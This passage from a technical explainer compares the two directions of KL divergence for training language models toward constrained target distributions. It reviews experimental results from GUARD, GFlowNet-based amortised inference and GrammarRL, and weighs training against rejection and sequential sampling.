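Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖q*). This follows from the earlier derivation of q*, and Korbak and colleagues show that it holds for any family of models, including networks that can't represent q*. Minimising either direction would give the same result if the network could match q* exactly, but leads to different mistakes when it can't.

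One example is a target with two peaks, AA and BB, and a very limited model that chooses its second token independently of the first. The table shows the best such model in each direction.

| Text | Target q* | Minimises KL(q*‖π) | Minimises KL(π‖q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| AB | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| BA | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| BB | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

KL(q*‖π) averages over texts from the target, so it heavily penalises a model that neglects either peak. The model therefore covers both, even though half its output is then AB or BA. KL(π‖q*) averages over the model's own texts, so it penalises writing AB or BA but barely notices that BB is missing. (A model that kept BB and dropped AA would do equally well.)

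Suppose now that AB and BA break a hard rule, so q* gives them zero probability. KL(π‖q*) then contains the term π(AB) log(π(AB)/0), which is infinite if π(AB) is above zero. Language models compute next-token probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero, so without a mask every model has an infinite divergence. Training cannot lower it, even by making a model that always breaks the rule break it only once in a billion texts. KL(q*‖π) stays finite because it multiplies the terms for AB and BA by their target probability of zero.

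Reinforcement learning avoids the infinity by giving a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, with β above zero. But a small β strongly favours the models that pass most often, and the easiest way for a limited model to pass is to repeat a few texts that reliably pass.

Dymetman demonstrates this with three-token texts that must start and end with the same token. There are three possible tokens, and the model has no access to the first one when it generates the last. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, although the target spreads its probability over nine texts. This collapse can't be the result of an already narrow target, which is how GX-Chen and colleagues explain such collapse.

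The other direction doesn't produce a usable model either, because the trained model passes only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model. Rejection sampling from the base model would be exact and take an average of 2.9 drafts per text, so there is little reason to train in this example.

### Does the loss of variety occur in practice?

Dymetman cites several studies in which reinforcement learning on checkable problems made a single attempt more likely to be correct. It also made a set of many attempts less likely to include a correct answer, sometimes less likely than with the base model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without a KL penalty, the variety of outputs keeps falling throughout training. The penalty preserves some variety but lowers training accuracy. It also suppresses valid steps to which the base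 model gives low probability, so it works best when the base model is already good.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use a family of divergences, some of which are compromises between the two directions. This lets a developer balance single-attempt precision against coverage, the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. The team reports better coverage than all earlier methods on theorem proving in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

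Dymetman is an author of that paper, the two on distributional policy gradients, and the GUARD paper below, so one circle of researchers produced much of the evidence. But others have reached similar conclusions. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to minimising KL(π‖q*), and approximates the other direction, KL(q*‖π), within groups of sampled answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared five penalties on a small simulated problem with many correct answers. Its own penalty, CoKL, kept more of the correct answers than penalties in either standard direction, at a similar rate of correctness.

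### Training first, then rejecting

Generating invalid texts is an easier mistake to repair than omitting valid ones. If a program rejects AB and BA from the model that covers both peaks, AA and BB remain in equal proportions, which is the correct distribution. This takes an average of two drafts per accepted text. Rejecting texts from the model that dropped BB can't restore BB.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* builds its method, GUARD, on this. It trains π with distributional policy gradients and then samples from it until a text passes. If π′ is the distribution after rejection,

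KL(q*‖π) = KL(q*‖π′) − log(share of drafts that pass)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so reducing the left side tightens the limit on both the remaining distortion and the number of drafts.

In one test, Gemma-2B had to use the word "amazing" in a text of 30 tokens. The base model did so in 0.23% of drafts and the trained model in 41.6%, so the average number of drafts needed to get one passing text fell from 435 to 2.4. In another test, GPT-2 had to write very happy endings for stories with sad beginnings, and training raised the pass rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

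Prompting the model to use the word "amazing" also raised the pass rate without training, but it made the texts more alike. On a measure of how many four-word sequences samples share, exact samples from the target scored 0.057, GUARD 0.067 and the prompted model 0.193. The prompted model also tended to use the word near the start. Prompting was still useful for generating early training drafts, because it avoided the slow phase in which hardly any drafts pass.

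### Amortised inference with GFlowNets

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) trains towards p(y)c(y) with a different objective, taken from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a given weight.

Write R for the weight of a finished text, here p(y)c(y). Imagine that the model could stop after i tokens or carry on and stop after j. If its probabilities are proportional to R, then

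R(first i tokens) × π(tokens i+1 to j) × π(end | first j) = R(first j tokens) × π(end | first i)

Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the condition's two sides, summed over all pairs of stopping points. The condition doesn't involve Z because it only compares texts with each other. The training texts can come from any source, including earlier successes that the model would rarely repeat.

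One experiment tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on generating uniformly random whole numbers up to 100. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the model produced valid numbers, but with very uneven frequencies. This is hardly a fault in PPO, because its reward was the same for every valid number and did not depend on how evenly they were spread.

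The arithmetic test is more informative. The model had to solve sums step by step with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. It learned from 50 problems with worked solutions and 1,000 with only answers, all using three or four numbers.

| Training | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
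| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO produced texts that scored well but weren't valid calls to the calculator, because it over-optimised a flawed score. A separate test involved classifying sentences from film reviews as fact or opinion. GFlowNet training beat ordinary fine-tuning with 10 labelled examples (71.4% against 64.3%) but was slightly behind with 50 (87.7% against 89.7%), so it seems to help most when there is little data.

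The models in these tests are old and small, and you can't tell how a method errs from the GFlowNet label alone. *Beyond Mode Collapse* points out that FlowRL, a later method based on the same idea, still minimises KL(π‖q*) and so can miss some of q*'s peaks.

### Training with the grammar mask on

Masking guarantees valid output but can force the model into bad choices. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, keep the mask and train the model to choose better within it. For each input, the model writes three random outputs under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the base model then scores each output in two ways:

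- The direct reward is the output's average log-probability per token, given the input.
- The reverse reward is the input's average log-probability per token, given the output. It favours outputs that preserve the input's information.

Training makes an output more likely if its combined reward is higher than the average for the other three outputs, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. It needs no correct answers. The frozen copy scores the outputs without the mask, because the mask rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens and can give a high probability to a token the model had given a very low one.

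Tuccio and colleagues tested Llama models on three tasks: translating English into glosses (written labels for signs in sign language), classifying scientific abstracts by field, and listing the names in a text. The scores below are out of 100. "Greedy" means always taking the most probable allowed token.

| Model | Method | Glosses | Abstracts | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Greedy masking | 34.2 | 38.4 | 43.5 |
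| 1B | Beam search | 39.0 | 38.5 | 59.0 |
| 1B | GrammarRL, greedy | 57.0 | 39.4 | 57.8 |
| 3B | Greedy masking | 62.8 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
| 3B | Beam search | 66.3 | 45.7 | 81.9 |
| 3B | GrammarRL, greedy | 68.6 | 49.2 | 81.2 |
| 8B | Greedy masking | 61.1 | 47.8 | 75.2 |
| 8B | Beam search | 63.2 | 51.2 | 85.7 |
| 8B | GrammarRL, greedy | 75.4 | 56.0 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat greedy masking in every case, by 9.8 points on average, but beam search on the untrained model did better than GrammarRL at listing names. Training gave consistent gains only with both rewards. With the reverse reward alone, the 8B model's score on names fell to 59.7, well below its score before training.

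These results don't show how close GrammarRL gets to q*, which isn't really its target. It rewards outputs that are probable and informative, and the tests use a single greedy output. Tuccio and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so the results may depend partly on chance.

### Choosing between training and sampling

Tuccio and colleagues also compared the 1B model with sampling methods that generate about ten times as much text per request. On glosses, GrammarRL scored 55.4 and importance sampling 30.2. On names, GrammarRL scored 57.7, about the same as sequential Monte Carlo at 57.8. On abstracts, importance sampling scored 44.2 and GrammarRL 40.0. Importance sampling used the reverse reward to choose among finished outputs, which evidently worked better there than training on it beforehand.

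Whether training saves computation depends on how rare acceptable texts are and how many texts the developer needs. GUARD used 800,000 drafts to learn the "amazing" criterion and then saved about 430 drafts per text, so it would take roughly 1,900 texts to recover the drafts used in training, not counting the computation for parameter updates. For the SQL queries in the previous section, rejection sampling needed only about two drafts per query, so training could save at most one of them.

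Training is also much less flexible than masking. Tuccio and colleagues acknowledge that a new grammar requires a new training run, whereas a masking engine can usually prepare a new JSON schema in seconds. Training might well suit a company that applies one fixed format to millions of documents. A service whose customers supply their own schemas can't train for each one, but it can train the model to follow schemas in general, as OpenAI did.

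Training alone can't guarantee that a model obeys a hard rule, because every forbidden text keeps some probability. A mask or a final check has to remain in place, as in GrammarRL and GUARD.

Tuccio and colleagues suggest using their trained model as the proposal for importance sampling or sequential Monte Carlo. This could reduce the number of particles needed, but the importance weights would have to use the original model's probabilities for p. With the trained model's probabilities, the program would converge to the trained model's version of the target, which would lack any peaks that model had lost. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* tried a similar correction, using its trained model to propose changes in a Metropolis–Hastings walk. The walk converged so slowly that the paper recommends plain rejection sampling and accepts the small distortion that remains.
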